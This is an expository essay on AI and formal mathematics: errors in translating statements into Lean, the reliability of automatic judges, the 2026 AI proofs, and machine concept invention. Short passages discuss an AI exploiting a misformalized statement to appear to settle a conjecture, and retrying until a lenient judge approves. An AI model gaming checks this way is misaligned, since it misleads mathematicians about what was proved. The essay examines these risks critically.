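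In one case, the textbook gave two conditions under which a function has a logarithm. One was that the function must send every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent's version required only that *some* loop with this property exist, and a loop that never moves always qualifies. The code compiled, but the condition had lost its content. Long runs were especially unreliable: with error messages available, 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps were judged faithful, compared with 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. (Harder statements presumably take more steps, so the editing isn't solely to blame.)

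The newest models do much better without any tools. The reviewers attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the others to GPT-5.2 rejecting correct translations in an unfamiliar style. Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

These results probably overstate the new models' ability somewhat. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and the review method misses about one error in six. Nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The set also contains no research-level mathematics, and it tests statements built from existing definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier studies hadn't measured whether AI translates definitions faithfully, and it provides a set of 200 graduate-level statements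 and definitions for testing how accurate the judges are.

### Do automatic judges agree with experts?

In a separate audit of 59 translations by Aristotle, Zhang's two-judge rule matched the majority of three human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. The reviewers agreed with one another about as often, from 76% to 91% of the time depending on the pair. They confirmed about 96% of the rule's acceptances but only 77% of its rejections.

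Ospanov and colleagues got a far worse result from a judge that uses back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean statement back into English and another compares that English with the original. The judge approved about 97% of the output of a translator called Herald, while people accepted only 63% to 70%. It gave a second translator, Kimina, nearly the same score, though people accepted 88% to 91% of Kimina's output. The judge's scores therefore barely distinguished a mediocre translator from a good one.

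But the translators had up to 128 attempts at each problem. When Herald had only one attempt, AI judging was slightly stricter than human judging, approving 50% of its translations on one half of the benchmark, compared with 55%. Each extra attempt gave the judge another chance to approve a wrong translation, and a search that stops at the first approval will accept many of them. A judge that scores single attempts well may therefore be unreliable when a system can keep trying until it gets approval.

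Back-translation into English can also hide the error. A model will naturally translate `n - 1` as "n minus 1", and a reader who doesn't know Lean's convention will see nothing wrong. Similarly, it will naturally translate `HasPolynomialGrowth` as "has polynomial growth", even if the definition says something else.

### Testing a statement before trusting it

People still judge other methods against expert review, but experts miss errors. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution to the DeepMind collection, yet errors have got through. Zhang's study used Lean to show that a majority of reviewers had approved at least three unfaithful translations, including one that was false because it omitted the assumption a ≤ b. In Rute's Lean forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Timothy Chow pointed out that an average referee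 would find it much harder to match a Lean theorem to a lemma in a preprint than to a well-known conjecture.

Proving simple consequences is a more mechanical check. If a definition of polynomial growth is right, it should be possible to prove that the integers have it, and trying to do so would have exposed the error at n = 0. More than a third of the statements in the DeepMind collection are supporting facts of this kind, either tests or basic properties of definitions. *ShadowBench* (2026) checks whether a statement implies certain auxiliary theorems, which it won't fully do if it is too weak, and whether it follows from others, which it won't if it is too strong. This method agreed with experts in 98.8% of cases, the best figure among these studies. However, it requires a good set of auxiliary theorems, which are formal statements that someone also has to get right.

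A translation can be tested by having a prover try to show that it is equivalent to a trusted one. A proof of equivalence is conclusive, but failure to find one is only weak evidence that the translations differ. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, a prover established equivalence for only 62%.

Having an automated prover try to prove or disprove a statement can also reveal errors in it. Firsching and Lezeau, who work on the DeepMind collection, suggest as a rule of thumb that a statement is likely misformalized if it or its negation is trivially provable. AlphaProof regularly attempts both across the collection, and most of the statements it settles turn out to be misformalized. Sometimes the error is in the mathematics rather than the formalization, as when AlphaProof refuted a remark about Erdős problem 730 with the counterexample n = 10003 and m = 10005.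 The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* also reports that proof agents were good at catching flawed formalizations.

This method can't catch a wrong statement that is as hard to settle as the right one. Its results may also become harder to interpret as provers improve. When AI could solve few open problems, a quick proof was a strong hint that the statement was wrong. Now a quick proof may just mean that the problem was easy for the model.

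Shared statements avoid some of these difficulties, because many people can examine them before anyone has a proof to defend. OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem used the statement already in the DeepMind collection, changing only technical details such as notation, so the company couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit its proof. But many areas lack the definitions needed to write such statements. In November 2025, Kevin Buzzard noted that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem, couldn't yet be stated in Mathlib. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and neither was defined in the library.

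### How Mathlib's Riemann statement got its last condition

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of why formal statements need care, partly because the first attempt had a gap. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes what happened. Loeffler originally stated that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s isn't a negative even integer, then s has real part 1/2. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg asked about s = 1, where the function has a value only because Lean requires one.

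Nobody had chosen the value of Mathlib's zeta function at s = 1. Mathlib builds the function in several steps, one of which subtracts 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 this is 1/0, which Lean defines as 0, and the later steps turn the result into some definite number. If that number had been zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero of the function with real part 1. The formal Riemann hypothesis would then have been false, for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

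After a delicate calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. This is about −0.98, so the original statement was correct by luck. They added a proof to Mathlib that the value isn't zero. The current statement explicitly excludes s = 1 anyway, so that readers don't need to know about the calculation.

Loeffler and Stoll combined two of the remedies here by having outside experts review the statement and proving a fact about the doubtful case. They could also have checked it against an earlier Lean statement of the hypothesis by Gomes and Kontorovich, which uses a different function. A proof that the two versions are equivalent would make a shared mistake less likely, but Loeffler and Stoll hadn't attempted one when they wrote the paper. They warned that an AI system might exploit this sort of oversight and leave mathematicians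 believing that it had settled a famous conjecture.

### Why no formal procedure closes the gap

All of these checks compare a formal statement with something else. If that is also formal, such as a test lemma or a second definition, software can make the comparison, but somebody then has to confirm that the lemma or definition is right. If it is an English sentence or an idea in someone's head, no proof can connect the two, because a proof relates only formal statements. A formal procedure can still reduce the question to statements that people find easier to judge. For example, people can recognise the two properties that determine the zeta function more easily than they can follow Mathlib's construction of it.

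Sometimes the original question is too vague for any formal statement to match it exactly. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind, and people trying to formalize it found that the question needed several more assumptions. The website now has a more precise version. Formalizing a question like this makes people decide what they want to ask, which is useful even if nobody ever proves the result.

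Formalizing what counts as an answer can be just as hard. The guidelines on Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page discuss questions of the form "Which natural numbers have property P?" A system could reply "the set of natural numbers that have property P" and prove this correct in one line. A rule against that reply wouldn't exclude the same answer written another way, so a mathematician has to judge whether an answer is informative.

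Better AI narrows the gap when the task is to translate a clear source. The newest models made far fewer confirmed errors than the GPT-5.2 agent, even allowing for the weaknesses of the comparison. AI can also write test lemmas and try to refute statements far more easily than people can.

But as translation errors become rarer, a larger share of a judge's warnings will be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. They calculate that when the share of unfaithful translations falls from 30% to 1%, the share of real errors among the judge's rejections falls from 79% to 8%. Judges therefore have to improve along with translators. AI judges may also share the translators' misunderstandings, since different language models make correlated errors.

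When the source is ambiguous, an AI system can list the possible readings and ask which one the author meant. That would help a mathematician who is stating a new theorem, but Erdős died in 1996 and can't be asked. Adamczewski and Bloom had AI draft the Lean statements for 18 of the 68 conjectures in their benchmark, and Bloom reviewed each draft. Where a problem allowed several questions, they picked the one that seemed to capture its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

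## What does theory-building require beyond proving theorems?

Mathematicians may learn very little from a theorem even when its formal statement is faithful and its proof has been checked. Much of the power of mathematics comes from theory-building, and a well-chosen definition can make hard problems routine.

### What the idea of a group achieved

Suppose we multiply numbers from 1 to 6 but keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, so 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 1. Fermat claimed in 1640 that multiplying six copies of any one of these numbers this way gives 1. For 3, the ordinary product is 729, which is 7 × 104 + 1. The same works for any prime p, with the numbers from 1 to p − 1 and p − 1 copies.

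Other facts look similar but have little to do with primes. The fourth power of any number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 ends in 1. If you apply the same rearrangement to three cards six times, whatever it is, the cards return to their original order. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it filling the same space, and performing any one of them 24 times returns every face to where it started.

All of these are examples of a group, which is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them. Under this rule, a(bc) must equal (ab)c, one member must change nothing when combined with the others, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. One theorem then covers every case. In a group with N members, combining N copies of any member gives the member that changes nothing.

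To see why, you can start with 1 and keep multiplying by 2, again taking remainders after dividing by 7. You get 2, 4, 1, which repeat in a cycle of length 3. Starting from 3 gives 6, 5, 3, another cycle of length 3, and together they use each of the six numbers once. In any finite group, repeatedly combining with a fixed member splits the group into cycles like these. Because of the inverses, the cycles never merge and all have the same length. That length therefore divides N, so N steps take you round a cycle a whole number of times.

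Euler extended Fermat's little theorem beyond prime moduli, and Lagrange found a related fact about rearranging the unknowns in an equation, long before anyone had defined a group. As Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematical Understanding*, the nineteenth-century axioms for groups unified examples from number theory, geometry and the study of equations. A student who has checked that an example satisfies the axioms can now apply the general theorem without proving it again for that case.

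### Concepts as new moves in a search

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2025), Asvin G., a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, offers an explanation of why definitions help so much. The search for a proof has far too many possible paths for anyone to try them all, and Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes this search.

An explicit concept gives a solver a move that didn't exist before, while an implicit concept changes which existing moves it tries first. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned which moves looked promising, but the legal moves stayed the same.

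A chessboard puzzle shows the difference. The task is to cover the board with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. Every attempt fails, but you learn almost nothing from a failed attempt about the arrangements you haven't tried. No arrangement can work, because each domino covers one dark and one light square, while the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Better judgement about where to put the next domino would never have led to this argument, because counting colours isn't a way of placing dominoes.

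Euler made the same kind of step with the seven bridges of Königsberg. People had tried and failed to find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Euler noticed that whenever you enter a piece of land you also have to leave it, so every piece except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, so no such walk exists. Counting bridges this way takes seconds and works for any city.

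Naming an idea also lets other people learn it and combine it with their own. Asvin G.'s example from chemistry is Mendeleev, who arranged the elements by atomic weight and by shared chemical properties. Neither idea alone predicted anything new, but the combined table had gaps, and gallium later filled one of them.

### Why no checker can score a definition

Lean would accept both a definition of "group" and a definition of "number with exactly four 7s among its digits". Neither definition is true or false. People can test whether a formal definition matches an idea they already have, but they can't do this when the definition introduces a new idea.

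A definition's value may take decades to appear. Avigad uses the zeta function to show that writing a definition can be a substantial achievement. Riemann introduced the function in its modern form in 1859, and Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin used it to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. AlphaProof gets feedback from Lean after every move, whereas a system rewarded for good definitions would have waited 37 years for feedback on this one. Even then, it would have been hard to divide the credit between the definition and the work that followed.

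Unlike someone proving a theorem, someone looking for a definition often has no fixed target unless an unsolved problem supplies one. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) lists pressure from unsolved problems as one of four ways mathematical concepts arise. Two of the others are analogy and linking distant fields. According to the paper, skill in one of these probably doesn't imply skill in another. If so, recent AI proofs are weaker evidence about AI's ability to build theories than they seem.

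### Measuring the worth of a concept

The most obvious measure is how much a concept shortens proofs. Avigad gives a good test case. The product of two sums of two squares is always another sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². School algebra proves this in one line:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The line is correct but doesn't explain why the result holds. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

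Which proof is shorter depends on whether the library already includes the Gaussian integers. If it does, the second proof takes one sentence. If you have to set them up first, the algebraic proof is much shorter. Mathematicians like the second proof anyway, because enlarging the number system and studying its symmetries is now a basic method of number theory.

A fairer measure would count the length of a whole library, including definitions, and credit each concept with the space it saves. The limit of this approach is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. But a very short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms by trying every possible text and keeping the valid proofs, which compresses the theorems extremely well without explaining any of them. Another objection, from Asvin G., is that compression takes no account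 of the questions a concept opens up. The zeta function summarised known facts about primes, but it also let people ask where it equals zero, and much of modern number theory grew out of that question.

Asvin G. proposes five qualities of a good concept and calls the list incomplete. A poor concept can have most of them, and a good one can seem to lack them:

| Quality | Asvin G.'s example | How it can mislead |
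|---|---|---|
| Information density: one step does the work of many | Counting colours settles the chessboard puzzle | Call a board "good" if dominoes can cover it. One step now answers the question, but checking whether a board is good is as hard as before |
| Breadth: it helps with many problems | Counting bridges works for every city | "A set with any rule for combining members" covers more cases than "group", but almost nothing is true of all of them |
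| Decomposability: it splits a problem into parts that can be checked | Germ theory turned "the patient didn't improve" into separate questions about bacteria, drugs and immunity | The Riemann proof has almost 1.5 million entries that a kernel can check one by one, and hardly anyone can follow it |
| Generativity: it opens new questions | Euler's bridges led to the general theory of networks | Numbers with exactly four 7s also raise endless questions, such as how many of them are prime |
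| Transfer: it connects fields | V − E + F links counting to the shape of a surface | "Ideals" helped Dedekind understand algebraic numbers before he and Weber extended them to functions, so an early count of fields would have undervalued them |

(V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces when a network divides a surface into simple patches. On a sphere, V − E + F is always 2, as with a cube's 8 − 12 + 6. On a doughnut it is 0.)

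These qualities are still useful for describing concepts that people already admire, but trying to maximise one causes problems. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He thinks AI makes this worse because it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it stands for. This specification gap is wider than the one for theorems, since mathematicians don't agree even informally on what makes a concept good.

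### Thurston and Avigad on understanding

The geometer William Thurston thought the purpose of mathematics was human understanding. In a 1994 essay that both Tao and Avigad quote, he said mathematicians succeed when people can think more clearly about mathematics, and he rejected the idea that they have a quota of theorems to meet. He gave the example of people new to computers, who might print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then discover they hadn't really wanted it. He thought the dispute over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem also reflected a desire for understanding, since few people doubted the theorem.

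Avigad tries to make the vague goal of "understanding" more definite by treating it as a set of abilities. As Poincaré complained, a reader can confirm every line of a proof without seeing why the lines come in that order. Someone who understands the proof can do more, such as see how a person might have found it. Unlike Thurston, who limits understanding to people, Avigad wants the same account to apply to students, experts, communities and computer programs. Avigad's approach also suggests a practical way to test an explanation, by checking whether readers can do something they couldn't do before.

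### Which comes first, the framework or the problem?

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a former research mathematician, uses his own work to argue that developing the framework is the hard part. His example is Theorem 0.5 of an old preprint of his, on structures called Garside categories. He considers it his second-best result, yet the proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are in place, and even stating the theorem was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

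Those definitions, numbers 2.4 and 9.3 in the preprint, turned out to matter more than the theorem. They later appeared in a 700-page book on the subject. Bessis also used Definition 9.3 to solve a classical problem in his field, which made his reputation. He calls the side of himself that solved the problem "a social parasite" of the side that wrote the definitions.

This is one person's recollection of his own work, but it is unusually specific. It also gives some support to the opposite view, that theory mostly grows out of attempts to solve problems, since the definition proved useful on a problem that other people already cared about. Bessis himself quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who cares most about definitions but thinks nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, without a problem that can't be solved otherwise. According to Understanding AI, Tao told an interviewer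 in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a solution would require new mathematics or a new connection between fields.

Even a failed attempt at a proof can produce a concept. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. As he recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he began with the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37, 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18, 24, and the gaps between those are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant row, and that the constant is 1 × 2 × ... × n. This didn't help him prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them later.

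Gowers's essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written a quarter of a century ago, is about the two temperaments behind this disagreement. Problem solvers value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems. For theory builders it is the other way round. Gowers describes the difference as a spectrum and thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along it.

Bessis agrees that solving problems and developing concepts used to go together, but he worries that AI will separate them. A mathematician who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly found a new idea, so institutions could reward theorems and get concepts as well. An AI system may be able to solve the conjecture without one. Asvin G. suspects that people rely on concepts so heavily because they compute slowly, and that a machine that can search much further needs them less. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician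 who studied the AI solutions from the first round of First Proof, in February. Litt found that human authors often invented useful objects and terminology as they worked, while the models "just plow ahead".

The Riemann proof is evidence on the other side, because it relies on Claude's surprising idea of using a long chain of theta lifts. A hard enough problem may therefore lead AI systems to new ideas too. But for such an idea to become part of a theory, somebody has to extract it from the proof and show where else it applies.

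### The medallists' letter and the Leiden Declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published an open letter, reproduced in full in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then spend years discussing, simplifying and turning into textbooks. The companies treat the solution as the goal. The signatories warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", and complained that rushed announcements left no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. They also said that AI could accelerate genuine understanding. More than 7,000 people had signed within a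 week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign the letter. He felt that it treated conceptual understanding as the one right priority, which would make the temperament of many mathematicians, including his own, wrong. Lior Pachter, who writes about computational biology, accepted the criticism of the companies, but argues in *Align AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians haven't put understanding first either, or looked after students and ideas as carefully as the letter claims. This is a fair point about the past, and Bessis would agree with much of it, but a profession that already overvalued theorems has more reason to worry when they become easy to produce.

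The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference the year before, had come out in June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It is more practical than the letter. Its drafters worried that people would start choosing research questions because AI can answer them, rather than because experts think they matter. They suggested that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated results, with formal verification where appropriate.

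Tao's essay explains why such descriptions would soon be in short supply. He divides the life of a proof into five stages: finding it, checking it, explaining it clearly, persuading the community to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI speeds up the early stages far more than the late ones, so proofs pile up in between, a condition he calls "proof indigestion". He proposes that a result should not be published, even if a computer has checked the proof, unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

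OpenAI's October release, with its hundreds of manuscripts, came less than two months later. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede say many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with it. Some complaints were about procedure, because the company announced results before the usual review and with little open dialogue. De Toffoli and Duede think there is also a deeper reason. A traditional proof lets any mathematician, at least in principle, see why a theorem is true. If nobody can follow the proof, everyone has to take the result on trust.

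Calling a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "empty" because nobody understands it goes too far. Mathematicians have written hundreds or thousands of papers that assume the hypothesis, as the mathematician Ken Ono points out in an interview summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. With a proof, those results would no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

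Asvin G. had imagined an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 pages of Lean that contained no reusable ideas, and asked whether that would count as mathematics. The real proof was far longer. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, soon after the proof's release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge warned in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

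Part of the difficulty was avoidable. Alpöge said the written version ran to 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real length was 60,000 pages, and he guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. In his announcement, he had predicted that others would simplify the proof massively, and "likely immediately" (quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

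Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, some colleagues and Claude published a version of the Riemann hypothesis proof that was 99.6% shorter, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. It has 76,000 lines and passed independent computer checks. The team also published a version meant to be easier to read, which is about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines. That difference is a good reason not to use length as a measure of understanding.

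In the interviews that HeadTopics summarises, Litt says people might fail to understand an AI proof either because it is badly explained or because it is too complex for anyone to get through in a lifetime. The shorter version of the Riemann proof suggests that the problem there was mostly bad explanation. That version has 76,000 lines, about nine times as many as *LeanMarathon*'s Lean version of a single research paper, so reading it would take a lot of work but not a lifetime.

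The proof's outline is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in a single estimate. The estimate limits how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value throughout certain very long stretches of the number line. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would push the count past that limit, so no such zero exists. By symmetry, any nontrivial zero with real part below 1/2 would be paired with one above 1/2, so all the nontrivial zeros must lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

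Root.cz reports that Michael Rubinstein has published a 15-step account of the core argument. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number from 0 to 999 that is divisible by 1,000 has to be 0. Two expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, give the details in ordinary mathematical language. AI wrote much of both, and no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full.

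AI can help with explanation as well as proof, and this is the best reply to the medallists. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, who was also interviewed, hopes AI will become better than people at interpreting proofs and explaining them patiently. Timothy Nguyen, also at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, because its proof spans thousands of pages and decades of work. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof too.

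However, a simpler proof doesn't always explain why a theorem is true. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem used a computer to check 1,482 cases, and a 1997 proof reduced the number to 633. Asvin G. observes that mathematicians remained dissatisfied, and Tao says there is still no conceptually clear proof. Tao also warns that AI-written explanations can be too smooth. A human author tends to slow down or apologise at the hard parts, which shows readers where to concentrate. If every step looks equally easy, people can read the text quickly and learn little.

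Avigad's emphasis on abilities suggests looking next at whether number theorists can apply the method to their own problems. One early sign came on 29 November, when the company Axiom announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The formal proof compiles but assumes three results from the literature, and according to Root.cz someone still has to confirm that its versions of them match the published theorems. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas of the original proof to take years.

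## Can AI systems invent useful mathematical concepts?

Programs have been inventing mathematical concepts since the 1970s, and mathematicians have found a few of those concepts worth studying. In 2026, AI systems contributed new ideas to several famous proofs. But there is no clear case yet of mathematicians building a theory on a definition made by an AI system.

### AM, Graffiti and HR

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, looked for interesting concepts and conjectures rather than a proof of a given theorem. It started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules suggested tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or varying its definition. Others scored tasks by how interesting they seemed, and AM always worked on the task with the highest score. One rule was to take a promising function and look for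 inputs with extreme outputs. Applying this rule to the function that gives a number's divisors, AM looked for numbers with very few divisors and found the primes. It also conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way.

Other researchers soon disputed how much of this Lenat had supplied. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the thesis didn't match the program closely enough for readers to tell which discoveries came from general rules and which from special-purpose code. Lenat could also steer a run by telling AM that a concept interested him. That same year, he and John Seely Brown argued that AM had found good concepts because it stored each one as a short program in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. They said this stopped working as the definitions grew longer, so AM no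 longer found good concepts.

Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz began developing in the mid-1980s, had more influence on mathematicians. It proposes inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines. One conjecture was that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points, no two of which are joined by a line. In a row of three points, for example, the average distance is 4/3, and the largest such set (the two ends) has size 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and mathematicians have written dozens of papers on other Graffiti conjectures.

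Graffiti's best-known filter keeps a conjecture only if it holds for every graph in the program's collection and, for at least one graph, gives a tighter bound than all earlier conjectures. A conjecture therefore counts as interesting if it adds something to the existing list. People had already defined all the properties used in the conjectures, so Graffiti produced questions without inventing concepts.

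Simon Colton's HR, a program from the late 1990s, built new concepts from old ones with a handful of general operations, such as counting the members of a set. It ranked these concepts by a weighted sum of measures that included simplicity and novelty. It invented the refactorable numbers, each of which is divisible by the number of divisors it has. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. Colton conjectured that up to any given point there are at least half as many refactorable numbers as primes, and Joshua Zelinsky later proved this for all large enough numbers.

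Two mathematicians had already defined the same numbers in 1990, but HR found them independently. A machine's definition therefore led to a theorem by someone else more than twenty years ago. But number theory would be much the same without the concept, so one follow-up paper is not enough to count a concept as useful.

### Teaching a program what is interesting

Lenat, Fajtlowicz and Colton wrote their programs' measures of interest by hand. A system that explores mathematics by itself needs such a measure even more than those programs did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) compares such a system to an unmanned probe on a new planet, which has to select what is worth reporting back. Several recent systems try to learn a measure of interest.

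*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject. One neural network proposes conjectures and searches for proofs, and built-in constraints ensure that even an untrained network proposes well-formed statements. The network is trained to propose conjectures that are hard but that it can still prove. Minimo measures difficulty by how low a probability the network gave the proof before finding it. Any facts proved during a failed search also become training examples. In logic, arithmetic and group theory, Minimo's conjectures became harder as training went on. It also got better at proving human-written theorems in logic and arithmetic.

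However, difficulty is a poor measure of how interesting a statement is, since a long and pointless formula can be hard to prove. Minimo also can't introduce new terms, so it can explore only statements that its original vocabulary can express.

The system in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), by Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, can define concepts as well as state and prove conjectures. A short program scores how interesting each concept or conjecture is, and the search builds on those with high scores. A language model writes many such scoring programs and improves the best ones, much as AlphaEvolve does with constructions. A scoring program is rated highly if the search it guides reaches many concepts and results that people already value. In elementary number theory and the study of finite fields, the evolved programs did better than hand-written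 ones. But this measure rewards rediscovery, and the language model had presumably seen those concepts in training.

Another approach is to save results for reuse. LEGO-Prover (2023) built a library of more than 20,000 lemmas from its proofs and solved more contest problems than earlier systems. But in *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si found that the system hardly ever reused a lemma. Their experiments suggest that the improvement came mostly from its chances to correct itself. A system can therefore build a large library of lemmas without any of them working like a concept.

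In June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues, who run the First Proof tests, wrote that finding good definitions and conjectures is at least as important as proving theorems. They added that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI does it.

### Rediscovering the idea of a hole

An experiment can avoid part of this difficulty by asking a system to rediscover a concept whose value is already clear. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose homology, which uses linear algebra to count the holes in a shape. Homology explains why V − E + F (corners minus edges plus faces) is 2 for a sphere but 0 for a doughnut.

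The data consisted of spheres and doughnuts divided into triangles. Two tables described each surface. The first showed which points each edge joins, and the second showed which edges surround each triangle. The system received the height, width, rank and nullity of each table. (The rank is the number of independent rows, and the nullity is the width minus the rank.) The heights and widths give V, E and F. The nullity of the first table minus the rank of the second gives a number called b₁, which is twice the number of holes. For a tetrahedron, with 4 corners, 6 edges and 4 faces, b₁ is 3 − 3 = 0. For a doughnut it is 2. The system did not receive the formula for b₁ or V − E + F.

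Two agents trained against each other. A conjecturing agent steered a program that fits formulas to data. It earned its largest reward for producing a statement that an automatic prover could prove, and small rewards for longer statements. A sceptical agent tried to keep it from earning the largest reward by controlling how much attention each surface received. For example, the sceptical agent could bring in doughnuts as counterexamples to a pattern found on spheres. Simple checks excluded trivial statements.

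Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Statements produced | Used V − E + F | Used b₁ | Proved statements that used either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula-fitting alone | 750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No sceptical agent | 389 | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| No reward for provable statements | 750 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Full system | 410 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

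Only the full system connected the two ideas, in a statement like "if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F = 2". It did so again on a harder set that included surfaces made of several separate pieces. The experiment ran on an ordinary laptop.

This is good evidence that feedback from proofs and counterexamples can lead a system towards a valuable concept without a direct reward for finding it. But the experimenters had supplied much of the answer through their choice of inputs. They acknowledge that realising such tables and their algebra capture shape was a historical breakthrough, and that their experiment can't fully control for this. In addition, more than nine in ten of the full system's statements used neither idea. People who already knew homology could pick out the good ones, as Lenat could recognise the primes, but nobody would have that advantage in a new field.

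### What was new in the proofs of 2026

The systems that produced the famous proofs were not asked to invent concepts, so any new ideas in their work were a means of completing the proofs.

The unit distance proof combined mostly known methods in a new way. Erdős's construction uses grids in which one distance occurs in many directions. In a grid of whole-number points, for example, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Such facts belong to the theory of the Gaussian integers, and the counterexample draws on algebraic number theory, the general study of such number systems. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from August, Schneier (2026) points out that most experts had been trying to prove the conjecture, and argues that a number theorist deliberately looking for a counterexample would probably have found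 one.

A proof can be important without containing new concepts. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Gowers wrote that no AI-generated proof before OpenAI's had come close to meriting a top journal. People could also build on its method. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026) reports that Will Sawin of Princeton sharpened the result after nine mathematicians had verified it and written it up.

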